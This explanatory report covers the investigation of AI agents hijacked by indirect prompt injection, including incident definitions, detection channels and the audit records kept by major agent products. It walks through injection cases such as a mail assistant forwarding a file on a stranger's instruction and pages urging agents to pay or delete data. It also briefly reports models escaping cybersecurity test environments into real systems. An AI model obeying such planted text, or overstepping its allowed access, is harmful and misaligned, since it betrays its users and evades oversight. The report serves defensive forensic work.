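# Incident Reporting and Forensics for AI Agents Hijacked by Third-Party Content

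## What a hijacking is and when it counts as an incident

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, for example to search files, send email, run commands or fill in web forms. It reads a lot of text that neither its user nor its maker wrote. An indirect prompt injection is an attempt to control an agent by placing instructions in this third-party content, where the agent may treat them as commands. It becomes a hijacking when it causes the agent to take an action its user or operator did not want.

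The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and the number of products vulnerable to indirect prompt injection has grown since. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) lists web-browsing agents, chatbots with search, and single-purpose tools that extract product data from shop listings or watch pages for changes among these products. Coding agents also read bug reports and log files, and mail assistants read messages from strangers. Anyone investigating a hijacking therefore has to establish both what the agent read and what it did, and different organisations often hold those two records.

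### How third-party text becomes a command

Agents from different makers run on much the same loop. The agent framework, the software around the model, assembles the context, which is all the text the model is given for a particular output. The model then produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a request to run a function. If it is a tool call, the framework runs the function and adds the result to the context, and the model produces its next output from the longer text. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026), a forensic study of the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, describes the same loop, with a memory that carries facts over from earlier sessions.

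In a hypothetical case, a firm (the deployer) runs a mail assistant for its staff, and an employee asks it to summarise the morning's unread messages. The framework builds a context from the firm's standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of the available tools and the employee's request. The model outputs a call to fetch the messages, and the framework fetches them and adds their text to the context. One message, from someone the employee has never met, contains an instruction to forward a certain file. The model then outputs a call to search for that file, followed by a call to send it, and the framework carries out both through the employee's mail account. The employee receives an accurate summary of the morning's mail that doesn't mention the forwarding. The file was a plan of the office car park, so sending it did little harm.

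The email could have this effect because the model has no separate channel for instructions. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, describes how the user's instructions and outside material enter the model as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments) and pass through the same layers. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Databases can reliably prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which mark part of the input as data that the database engine will never execute. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so it has no equivalent way to separate data from instructions. Developers can mark outside text as data,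 or train models to give it less weight than their instructions. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but David C doubts that any of them will ever eliminate the risk completely.

The model also cannot identify hostile text by its influence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that legitimate evidence changes an agent's behaviour too. If an email mentions that a meeting has moved, a good assistant updates the calendar. If a colleague asks for the car-park plan, the employee may well want the assistant to send it. For the same reason, investigators cannot establish a hijacking just by showing that an email influenced the agent. They must also show that the action went against what the user or operator wanted, which requires some record of their wishes.

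### Five states that public reports often blur

A report of a "hijacked agent" may refer to any of five states of affairs. In the mail example they look like this:

1. A flaw exists. The assistant takes in strangers' text and can send files without asking anyone.
2. Someone has planted hostile content. The email is sitting in the inbox.
3. An agent has read it. The framework has placed the email's text in the context.
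4. The agent obeyed. The model produced the call to send the file and the framework ran it, which makes this a hijacking.
5. Someone suffered harm. The car-park plan harmed nobody, but a payroll list might have.

Each state requires the ones before it but does not guarantee the next. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* treats the presence of an injection and the success of an attack as "distinct events", and warns that a detector trained to find injections may be reacting to attack-like wording without showing whether the attack controls the response. An alert from such a detector is therefore evidence of planted content that has probably reached an agent, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent obeyed.

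The first two states also need different fixes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents partly by whether they lie in the system or in its surroundings. Weak input checking is a fault in the system that its developer can correct. A web page with malicious text is part of the surroundings, and a deployer can block the site.

Security research also complicates the count, because a researcher who demonstrates a flaw deliberately takes an agent through the first four states. Red-teamers did this to Microsoft 365 Copilot with an email, in the case known as EchoLeak. Such a demonstration proves that a hijacking is possible, but not that an attacker has carried one out. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on incident reporting that draws on 23 experts, reports an extensive academic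 literature on attacks against AI but "relatively few documented operational incidents". It cites earlier studies in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords. Poor records may also contribute to the scarcity, since a hijacking that nobody can reconstruct will not appear in the literature as one.

Some frameworks hold risky tool calls until a person approves them, and OpenClaw has a component for this. If the employee had seen the request to send the file and declined it, the email would have steered the model, but the agent would have taken no unwanted action. Under the definition used here, this borderline case is a failed hijacking, though a security team would still want to know about it.

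### Incident or hazard

The most widely used vocabulary for such events comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and it turns on harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of them, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of at least one of four kinds:

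- injury to people or damage to their health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), the OECD's later proposal for a shared reporting format, repeats both definitions unchanged.

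Only the fifth state is an incident in this sense. A hijacking without harm is a near miss, which Perset and Aranda classify as a hazard. Hostile text that an agent read and ignored is also a hazard if it could plausibly have worked. A flaw can be one too, since their notes include elements of a system's design and operating context among hazards. Planted content is the least certain of the five because its classification depends largely on whether any agent with useful permissions is likely to come across it.

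The threshold for harm is lower than the list suggests, since financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation both count as harm to property. "Use" includes deliberate misuse for purposes the system was never meant to serve, so an attacker's use of somebody else's agent clearly falls within the definition. If the mail assistant had forwarded the payroll list, the firm would probably have had an incident as soon as the message left, because laws protect personal data. With a confidential price list, it could take months to tell whether there was an incident, because the harm depends on what the recipient does with the list. Anyone filing a report in the first week may have to call the event a hazard and correct the label later.

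Security teams define an incident differently. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that security reporting outside AI assumes an attacker, a victim and an exploited weakness, and that it needs more information about the attacker than harm-based reporting does. A team that follows this approach would treat the forwarded car-park plan as a compromise, whatever the file contained. Both usages are legitimate, but a report that uses the word "incident" without specifying which one it follows will mislead some readers. Statutes define a serious incident more narrowly.

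An agent can cause harm without having been hijacked. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic left cybersecurity test environments and broke into real systems, but no third party is known to have instructed them. OpenAI attributed its models' actions to attempts to complete the evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access in the three cases the company reported in July to a misconfigured test environment. Investigators of a hijacking look for the text that caused it and for whoever wrote that text. When an agent oversteps unprompted, there is no such text, so they examine the task, the model and the limits placed on it.

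### Why ordinary computer forensics falls short

A conventional investigation of a break-in looks for things that should not be there, such as a malicious program or a login from an unfamiliar place. The mail example has neither. The firm installed the framework itself, the sending tool worked as designed, and the mail server received valid credentials from the employee's own account. David C describes the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider who lacks its privileges can induce it to use them on the outsider's behalf. Every permission check passes because the model does hold the permission. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want incident reports to record which identity stood behind each tool call, and whether the agent was using a person's access rights or its own. Some hijacked agents will go on to install malware or leak passwords, and ordinary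 methods can find those consequences but will not show why the agent acted.

The explanation lies in the context, which is among the first evidence to disappear. Forensic investigators have long ranked evidence by how quickly it decays, an order of volatility, so that they can collect the most perishable first. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes such a ranking for AI systems and places the assembled context second of nine, behind only the working memory of the processors that run the model. Unless somebody has logged the context, it usually disappears when the request ends. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw keeps detailed session transcripts, including tool calls and their results, but does not store the context as the model received it. The files that feed the context, such as the agent's memory and settings, may also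 have changed by the time an examiner opens them. An email tends to stay in the mailbox, but a web page can be back to its harmless version an hour later.

Replaying the event is a weak substitute. Gruber and Hilgert held constant everything they could control and still could not make OpenClaw behave identically from run to run. The same request for a reminder sometimes produced a scheduled job and sometimes an edit to a notes file, so that even the location of the evidence varied. They give three reasons:

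- the model samples its output with an element of chance
- the framework assembles a slightly different context each time
- outside services return different answers at different moments

Configuration files, credential stores and folder layouts stayed the same across runs, so parts of the examination can proceed as on any other computer. A fourth difficulty, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn about, is that an outside provider hosting the model may have updated or withdrawn it since the incident. If the firm feeds the suspect email to its assistant again and nothing happens, the email may still have caused the original forwarding. A successful replay shows that the email can cause the forwarding, but it cannot prove that it did so on the day.

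The established standards for digital evidence are still useful. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say the standards already cover perishable evidence and the chain of custody, the documented history of who handled an item. But the standards do not cover in detail prompts, retrieved text and tool-call records as kinds of evidence.

### Who holds the evidence

No single party to a hijacking is likely to have the whole record. The table lists what each might be able to supply in a case like the mail assistant's.

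| Party | Likely to hold | Likely to lack |
|---|---|---|
| User | The original request, any approvals, the mailbox; on a self-hosted assistant, the session transcripts as well | The model's internals |
| Deployer | The system prompt, logs of requests and tool calls, results of policy checks, the document store the agent searches | The model's weights and training data |
| Framework developer | Source code and version history, which show how the framework builds the context and what it logs by default | Records of individual sessions |
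| Model provider | Weights, training data, the exact model version; possibly the full reasoning where customers see only a summary | What the user wanted, and what happened after the tool call |
| Tool provider (here, the mail service) | Time, account, recipient and attachment of the message sent | The reason for the call |
| Host of the content | The hostile text, earlier versions of it, the account that posted it | What the agent did after reading it |

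How much a party can prove about an incident depends on what evidence it can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with a hypothetical financial firm whose assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can correlate its logs, prompts and tool calls, but cannot inspect the model. The provider can look for poisoned training data. An outside regulator starts with the harmful outputs and whatever the firm hands over, so its conclusions carry the least confidence of the three. They conclude that the evidence that would best explain an incident is often the hardest for the party first affected to obtain.

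The rule fits poisoned training data better than it fits hijackings. When a sentence in an email caused the hijacking, the decisive record is the agent's context, which the deployer is well placed to keep. If the deployer kept it, it can do much of the investigation without the provider's weights. Otherwise, because the weights contain no copy of the email, the deployer must look for the content in the user's mailbox or with its host, which is the attacker if the agent read a page on the attacker's own website.

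## How hijackings are discovered

The public learns of hijackings through five channels: researchers who test products, scans of the public web, security firms' telemetry, monitoring of software packages, and complaints by users or victims. Most of the evidence from these channels in 2026 concerns flaws and planted text, and much less of it shows that an attacker took over a real user's agent.

| Channel | What it can show | What it misses |
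|---|---|---|
| Product tests | A flaw, and an agent that reads and obeys hostile text under test | Whether any attacker has used the flaw |
| Web scans | Planted content on public pages | Email, private documents and most social media; whether any agent read or obeyed the text |
| Security firms' telemetry | Planted content on pages that a firm's products come across, and possibly an agent's visit to them | What the agent did next; traffic that the firm's products never handle |
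| Package monitoring | Malicious code or instructions in a package, which may be the result of a hijacking | Why the code is there; hijackings that never touch a package |
| Complaints | Harm, and sometimes the unwanted action behind it | Whatever the victim does not notice or does not connect with an agent |

### Researchers testing products

Tests give the clearest evidence that an agent will obey hostile text, because the tester wrote the text and watched the result. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *AI agent security*, that four research teams had each broken AI agents in a different way within ten days. The attacks included one on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and one that poisoned an agent's memory. Deployers also ask for tests of their own systems. One customer of the security firm Darktrace ran a Gemini agent that could read inbound email and internal data, and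 wanted to know what would stop an instruction hidden in a message from making the agent delete or leak that data. Darktrace's team tried the attack against the customer's existing defences.

Success rates from such tests depend heavily on the system tested. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney describes a laboratory experiment at the security firm Forcepoint. The team set its success criteria in advance, then ran ordinary emails and emails with a hidden instruction through a summariser with no safeguards. The hidden instruction worked every time. This is a worst-case result and does not predict the rate for a commercial product with several layers of protection.

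Well-known products attract researchers, partly because vendors pay bounties for flaws. An assistant that a firm built for its own staff may never get the same attention.

### Scans of the public web

Planted text is easiest to find on the public web, since anyone can search an archive of it. In late April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, which publishes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. The researchers first selected pages containing phrases typical of injections. Google's Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage by its intent and by whether it fit the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. The classification and review were needed because most of the early matches came from papers and blog posts that explain prompt injection.

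Much of the rest was harmless. Site owners played pranks on AI assistants, told them what to include in a summary, asked them to promote a business, or tried to keep them away. A small number of pages were meant to steal data, and some to delete files on a user's machine. Google considered the destructive pages unlikely to succeed and saw few signs of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

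The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the count could have risen from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Snapshots also vary in size, and a larger one will contain more planted text even if attackers have done nothing new. The increase fits Google's conclusion that interest is growing, but it is not enough to support a forecast.

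*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* gives absolute numbers. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate sites), for 3,963 phrases. They grouped similar matches, inspected them by hand, and kept 12,075 of the 27,860 candidates as injections. These were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts, because one operator can put the same text on thousands of pages. Operators had placed 81% of the injections on their own sites, and fewer than 2% came from people commenting on someone else's site.

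Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that index machines connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387. The researchers sorted these by purpose, with some injections counted under more than one:

- about 8,900 tried to disrupt AI systems, mostly by asking for nonsense
- about 4,100 told AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material
- about 3,100 tried to make automated visitors give themselves away
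- about 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a person
- 13 asked for secrets or for an agent's system prompt

About 2,600 more had no clear purpose. Of the disruptive injections, 157 contained commands, some of them destructive. Most of the collection therefore seems to come from site owners in dispute with scrapers, and few of the injections would do serious damage even if every agent obeyed them.

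Planted text often lasts. The study found that where the Internet Archive held a copy of a page from a year earlier, that copy already contained an injection in 66% of cases. But when the researchers returned in January 2026 to the injections they had found in ordinary page elements, about a third had disappeared, some because job listings had expired or forms had changed. An investigator who starts looking for the source of a hijacking three months late therefore has a fair chance of finding that the planted text is gone.

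*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* describes its figures as a lower bound. A search for known English phrases will miss injections that are in other languages, use unfamiliar wording or appear inside images. A hostile site can also serve the injection only to agents it recognises and show the archive's crawler a harmless page. No scan of this kind covers email, calendars or shared documents.

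Later figures also suggest that outright injections are rare. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined 217 million web responses for the security firm Signals Corps. HTTP headers are fields that a server sends with a page and that browsers do not display. By October 2026, 7,959 sites were using them to address AI agents, but Andrews found just 30 injection attempts. Signals Corps also read the llms.txt files of 113,457 sites, which contain site owners' guidance for AI systems, and found injection attempts in two. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* had found 5,408 injections in the headers of its Common Crawl sample, but that sample was more than five times as large as Andrews's, and the researchers counted every copy of a text and accepted every match in a header as genuine.

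### What security firms see

Security firms find hostile pages through telemetry from the products that protect their customers. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Palo Alto Networks' research team, drew on this telemetry. The attackers' most common goal was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). The report describes a dozen live cases, including attempts to force a purchase, donation or payment, obtain a company's contact list, and get a job candidate rated as highly qualified.

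These proportions differ sharply from those of the web study. Destructive and similar commands made up about 1% of the injections in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, while data destruction made up 14% in Unit 42's telemetry. Visible text accounted for under 2% in the web study and for 38% of Unit 42's delivery methods. The two teams probably collected different pages and classified them differently, since attackers are unlikely to have changed their habits so much in a few months. If so, neither set of percentages describes prompt injection as a whole.

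Unit 42 gives most space to a scam advertisement it had reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve it. Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review in a heading, but writes below it that it knows of no confirmed success against a working ad-checking agent. Because defenders have limited information about which attempts succeed, Unit 42 grades severity by what the attacker wanted, so a page rated "critical" may never have affected anyone.

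Forcepoint's evidence has the same gap. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, presents ten live pages that the firm's telemetry had flagged for phrases typical of injections. Their purposes include:

- sending a payment or a donation
- deleting files
- obtaining an access key
- reaching a site's administration page
- making an assistant refuse to answer
- advertising the site's owner

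Sewani writes that every case ends with an action in the real world, but names no victim and no agent that obeyed. The page listed under key theft also tells AI systems not to reveal the answer to what looks like a hacking puzzle, so it may not be an attack.

Adding the firms' cases together would count at least one case twice, because Forcepoint and Unit 42 both list a website with a request for agents to pay $5,000. The firms also publish new examples faster than they publish totals. In July, for example, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

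It is unclear whether anyone is organising this activity. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the Google and Forcepoint reports and noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani, however, takes the reuse of templates across sites as a sign of organised tooling. Reuse is common, and 54 templates account for 95% of the injections in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. But site owners who copied a line from a popular blog post would produce the same pattern, and the web study found no evidence of coordination.

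Unlike a web scan, telemetry could in principle show that an agent fetched a hostile page, if a firm's product handles the deployer's traffic and can identify requests that come from agents. Neither Unit 42 nor Forcepoint published a count of such visits.

### Software packages and criminal tools

Agents also read and install packages, which are bundles of code that developers share in public repositories. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reported in July that the security company ESET had found a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets in these repositories. Some packages are written specifically for agents, such as the "skills" on the marketplace ClawHub. After a malware campaign known as ClawHavoc, ClawHub now blocks releases that it judges malicious. Signals Corps scanned 81,535 ClawHub skills in September.

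An alert about a package can also reveal the result of a hijacking before anyone knows the cause, as it did in the compromise of the coding agent Cline. The alert alone shows only that a release contains something it should not. A hijacked agent, a dishonest maintainer or someone with a stolen password could have put it there, so investigators need other evidence to determine the cause.

Some researchers monitor the attackers. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools sold in closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain injections. Sellers also plan to put injections in online advertisements. One sample PDF was meant to make an agent send out spreadsheets. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many malware scanners, detected nothing in it because the instruction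 was its only malicious content.

An advertisement for a prompt injection tool is evidence of preparation, the stage before any content is planted. Proofpoint called the techniques experimental, doubted whether agents would process some of the samples as intended, and had not seen hidden-text injection used regularly or at large scale. Proofpoint researcher Yaniv Miron said that the vast majority of reporting on prompt injection still came from research and speculation rather than exploitation in the wild (Tarre, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, 30 July 2026).

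### Complaints by users and victims

A complaint is the most direct evidence that a hijacking has hurt someone, but complaints have revealed very little. In May, Darktrace's *Cómo pueden los ataques de inyección de prompts por correo electrónico* (2026) put the number of confirmed victims at "a handful".

A victim has to notice that something is wrong and then suspect the agent. The employee whose mail assistant forwarded the car-park plan would probably do neither, since the file was still in its folder. Even someone who found the message in their sent mail might think they had sent it by accident or that the assistant had made an ordinary mistake.

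Deployers are better placed than users to notice a hijacking. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, advises deployers to watch for unexpected file access or outbound connections, particularly after an agent has processed outside content. Such a rule might have caught the forwarded plan, but it would also flag many legitimate actions, because assistants are supposed to open files and send messages.

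### From planted pages to hijackings

Press coverage of the April reports often treated planted instructions as if they were hijackings. Google had counted text on web pages and had no data on which agents read it or what they did afterwards. AI News (2026) nevertheless reported that public web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" and attributed the warning to Google's researchers. Freestone (2026) wrote that attackers were now carrying out such attacks against production systems.

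The missing steps can be written as a product:

confirmed cases = pages planted × agent visits per page × share obeyed × share noticed

As an invented example, suppose 10,000 pages carry hostile instructions and agents visit each page 50 times a month, so they read hostile text 500,000 times a month. The table shows how many hijackings somebody would notice each month under different assumptions about the other two terms.

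| | Victims notice 0.1% | Victims notice 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Agents obey 0.01% of the time (50 hijackings) | 0.05 | 5 |
| Agents obey 1% of the time (5,000 hijackings) | 5 | 500 |

The lowest and highest results differ by a factor of 10,000, even though the number of planted pages never changes. Five confirmed cases a month could come from either 50 hijackings or 5,000, so investigators cannot infer the number of hijackings from confirmed cases without also estimating how many victims notice.

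Experiments only slightly narrow the estimate of what share of injections models obey. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, the researchers gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the injections they had found, each page in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models given the page as plain text followed it in 8% of runs. When models of all sizes received the server's raw response, the rate fell to 0.2%. However, about a quarter of those runs ended in errors because the pages were too long for some models, so the low figure overstates how well the models resisted.

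None of these models had tools, so the test measured influence on a summary, not unwanted actions. Gibney's unguarded summariser followed injected instructions every time, so the published results range from 0.2% to 100%. A real agent might do better than either test suggests, because its framework can block actions the model requests. It might also do worse against text an attacker wrote specifically for it, since most injections in the web study were generic.

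The number of visits is uncertain too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found lower rates of injection among the 10,000 most popular domains than among lower-ranked ones. If agents visit popular sites as people do, an average planted page may get very few agent visits. No comparable measurement seems to exist for the share of hijackings that victims notice.

### Whether few confirmed cases mean few hijackings

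Hijackings may have few confirmed victims because they are rare, or because they are common but the people affected usually do not notice. A lack of victim reports is consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart requires evidence that does not depend on victims noticing.

Criminals know about successful hijackings that their victims have missed. If hijacking agents were already a reliable source of income, sellers would have good reason to advertise their results, and Proofpoint would probably have found more than experimental tools in the forums. Proofpoint's explanation for the slow uptake is that deceiving people still works well, which matches the preference for cheaper methods that Pustozerova and colleagues report. Google's scan also suggests that successful hijackings are rare, since most of the planted text it found was amateurish. Both sources could miss some attacks,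 though. A state intelligence service does not advertise on criminal forums, and an attacker targeting a particular company would be more likely to send it an email than to publish a web page.

There is also good evidence that many victims would see nothing. About 87% of the injections in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* were invisible to a person looking at the page. One calendar invitation that Proofpoint examined appeared in the recipient's calendar without the recipient accepting it, and contained an instruction for the agent to remove the injected text once it had finished. Models sometimes point out the injection themselves. In the web study, closed-source models did so in 25% of runs and small models in 5%. But a warning is most likely when the attack has failed, and in six runs a model recognised the injection and followed its instructions anyway.

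The explanations can be tested separately for different kinds of harm. An unwanted payment appears on a bank statement, and people eventually miss deleted files. Some victims would blame a stolen card or a faulty disk, but if hijacked agents were often making payments or deleting files, more cases should have come to light by now. The lack of complaints is therefore reasonable evidence that these hijackings are still uncommon. It is almost no evidence about leaks, because the owner of a copied file still has the file. Unnoticed leaks could be as rare as fraudulent payments or far more common, and none of the 2026 measurements can be used to determine which.

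Deployers could start to fill this gap. Underhill recommends including prompt injection in incident response exercises to find out whether existing safeguards detect it. A firm could hijack its own mail assistant twenty times with a harmless instruction, without warning its staff, and count how often an employee or a monitoring system reported it. The result would apply only to that firm and that kind of attack, but it would replace one of the invented numbers in the table with a measured one.

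## What today's agent products record

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all give business customers some record of what their agents did. Microsoft's audit log identifies the files that Copilot opened but does not include their text. Anthropic stores transcripts that include much of what an agent read. OpenAI logs both messages and tool activity, but keeps the logs for only 30 days. None of the three companies says it stores the complete context as the model received it. Investigators therefore have to piece the context together from several records, some of which exist only if someone switched them on before the incident.

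### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. Microsoft creates an audit record when someone uses it, and a customer that has auditing switched on doesn't need to set up anything else. Administrators search the records in Purview, Microsoft's compliance portal. The most useful fields for investigating a hijacking are:

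- the user, the time and the program in which they used Copilot
- the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed, with their identifiers, names, locations and sensitivity labels
- what Copilot did with each resource (usually read, create or modify), and whether a policy blocked it
- the name and version of the agent and of the model
- the plugins involved, including a value that shows when Copilot searched the web
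- identifiers for the prompt and the response

The record does not include the text of the prompt or the response. An investigator can view that text in a separate Microsoft tool, activity explorer, if they have the required permissions and the customer has enabled the right policies. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says only that the tool "attempts to retrieve" the chat text.

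Suppose the employee in the car-park example had been using Copilot. The audit record should identify the stranger's email as something Copilot read, and an investigator could open it in the mailbox and find the instruction. A shared document is harder to investigate, because the record's identifier leads to the current version, which the owner may have rewritten since Copilot read it. The investigator would need an older version from the document's history.

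Each accessed resource also has a yes-or-no field for whether Microsoft's system detected a "cross prompt injection attack", the company's term for an indirect prompt injection. A "yes" helps investigators find the hostile text quickly, but it does not show that Copilot followed it. The field also reads "no" when the detector misses an injection, and missed injections are the most likely to have worked, so a "no" is weak evidence of safety.

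According to Microsoft's training material, the records also do not identify the device the person was using, and Microsoft does not support auditing of Copilot in Teams when transcripts are off.

### Anthropic's session transcripts

Companies on the Claude Enterprise plan can download records through Anthropic's Compliance API. The API's Activity Feed lists events such as sign-ins, new chats and file uploads, but it contains no prompts or responses, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*. Investigators need the session transcripts for those. Anthropic first added transcripts for its coding agent Claude Code and its office agent Cowork, as announced in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. It has since added transcripts for other products, including the Claude in Chrome browser extension.

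Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* describes each transcript as the sequence of user prompts, Claude's responses, and tool calls with their results. Since a tool result contains the text the tool fetched, the transcript of a hijacked session would often include the hostile instruction. The default download cuts off each tool call and each text entry in a result at 10,000 bytes, or fewer than 2,000 English words. An instruction near the bottom of a long web page could therefore be missing from the default download, so the investigator should request the larger limit of about 1 MiB.

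Several things that the model received are absent whatever limit the investigator chooses:

- the system prompt, which a placeholder replaces in sessions on users' machines
- the definitions of the available tools, and the settings of any MCP servers (programs that connect an agent to outside tools and data)
- images, PDFs and other content that isn't plain text
- the model's thinking, which it produces before a reply or a tool call

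The missing tool definitions could contain the cause of a hijacking. The model reads each tool's description, which an outside company may have written. If someone hid an instruction there, the transcript would show the unwanted action but not the text that caused it. A PDF that the agent receives as a file creates the same problem, unless a tool extracts its text into the transcript first.

Transcripts of sessions on users' machines can also make it unclear who wrote an instruction. Project instruction files appear as ordinary user messages, and so does the content of skills (add-on instructions that developers share) when the software sends it as message text. An examiner who reads only the transcript might conclude that the user asked for something that came from a downloaded skill.

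Each message in these transcripts has a "provenance" field that describes how Anthropic captured the message, not which website or sender the content came from. An empty field means that Anthropic itself captured the content. The value "client_asserted" marks an earlier assistant reply that the user's software supplied and that Anthropic could not match to anything it had captured, so somebody may have altered it. Other values mark unavailable content and placeholders, including one inserted where the software shortened the conversation to save space.

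Anthropic builds these transcripts from requests that reach its servers. If Claude asked to run a script, the transcript contains the command and any output the software sent back, but not what else the script did on the machine, which an investigator would need ordinary endpoint logs to find out.

### OpenAI's compliance logs and cloud agents

OpenAI offers its Compliance Platform to customers on its Enterprise and Edu plans. The logs are append-only, meaning that the platform adds new entries without changing old ones. The search company Elastic, whose software imports them, lists eight types. Four of these cover sign-ins, connections to outside apps, administrative changes and the findings of a code-scanning product. The other four are more likely to help explain a hijacking:

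- conversation messages, with their text, author, model and the tools used
- application logs, with the request sent to a connected app, any items it returned, the user and the conversation
- Codex logs, with the prompts, responses and tool calls of OpenAI's coding agent
- workspace agent logs, with each agent's runs, messages, memory access and connector calls

Workspace agents are OpenAI's cloud agents for teams. They can run on a schedule or answer in Slack, and connect to services such as Gmail and SharePoint. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) says the logs record when a run starts, finishes or fails, what the agent wrote, and when it requested and completed each connector call. They also record every read, write and deletion in the agent's memory. Those memory records would help if an injection in one session had planted a false "fact" that affected a later one. Customers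 can also retrieve each agent's full configuration and change history, so investigators can check whether somebody altered its instructions before the incident.

The account an agent acts through depends on where the agent runs. In ChatGPT, a workspace agent can use the employee's own connection to a service. In Slack, it generally uses a connection that belongs to the agent or its builder, because Slack cannot pause a run while each person signs in. If a hijacked agent in Slack forwards the car-park plan, the mail service will probably record the shared account as the sender. Investigators would need OpenAI's log to find out who, if anyone, started the run.

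Accounts of OpenAI's logs differ. Harmonic Security's *Securing ChatGPT Work* warns that the compliance logs for ChatGPT Work, another OpenAI agent product, contain prompts and responses but no files, actions or tool calls. Elastic's list includes requests to connected apps and the items those apps return. OpenAI may log the products differently, or may have changed the logs between the two descriptions. A deployer can check what its own workspace logs by running a harmless test task and exporting the resulting logs.

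All of these records cover finished products. A firm that built its own mail assistant by calling a model through an API gets much less from the provider. Anthropic's Compliance API contains no message text from such systems. OpenAI makes audit data available only after the firm turns on audit logging for its API account, according to OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*. The firm will depend mostly on its own framework's logs for the text that the assistant read.

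### A coding agent's session files

Coding agents often keep a detailed record on the developer's computer. Claude Code writes its transcripts to a hidden folder in the user's home directory. Anthropic warns that anything passing through a tool is saved there, including file contents, command output and pasted text. The software engineer Simon Willison (2025) found 379 MB of these logs on one machine.

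These files may be the best evidence available when a coding agent is hijacked. They can contain the bug report the agent read, the commands it ran and the output it received, in order and without the Compliance API's default cuts. The same folder also holds file snapshots and the agent's saved memory.

The files are also easy to lose. Claude Code deletes most transcripts after 30 days by default, and a user or administrator can change that period to as little as one day. Users can also turn transcripts off, or delete everything for a project with one command. However, current versions normally keep transcripts regardless of age if the session was started or most recently continued in the Claude desktop app. Anyone who suspects a hijacking should therefore copy the folder before doing anything else on the machine.

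The files are also not protected against changes. They are unencrypted text, and any program running under the developer's account, including the agent, can normally edit them. If the developer's company has an Enterprise plan that covers the session, an examiner can compare the files with Anthropic's copy. If both contain the same tool calls, it is unlikely that anyone altered the local file.

### OpenTelemetry

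OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does and sending the record to storage the customer chooses. Its basic unit is the span, which describes one operation with a name, a start time, an end time and a set of labelled values called attributes. A span can have a parent span, and the tree of spans this forms is called a trace.

In the car-park example, the top span would be the employee's request for a summary. Below it would be four calls to the model and three to tools. In the first three model calls, the model asks to fetch the messages, search for the file and send it, and in the fourth it writes the summary. An investigator could see from the tree that the agent searched for the file straight after fetching the morning's messages, which is a strong hint to look for the instruction in those messages.

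For these traces to be readable across products, different developers have to use the same names. OpenTelemetry has therefore published conventions for generative AI, whose attributes all begin with `gen_ai`. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a model-call span as a request to a model that produces a response or asks for a tool call. The main attributes are:

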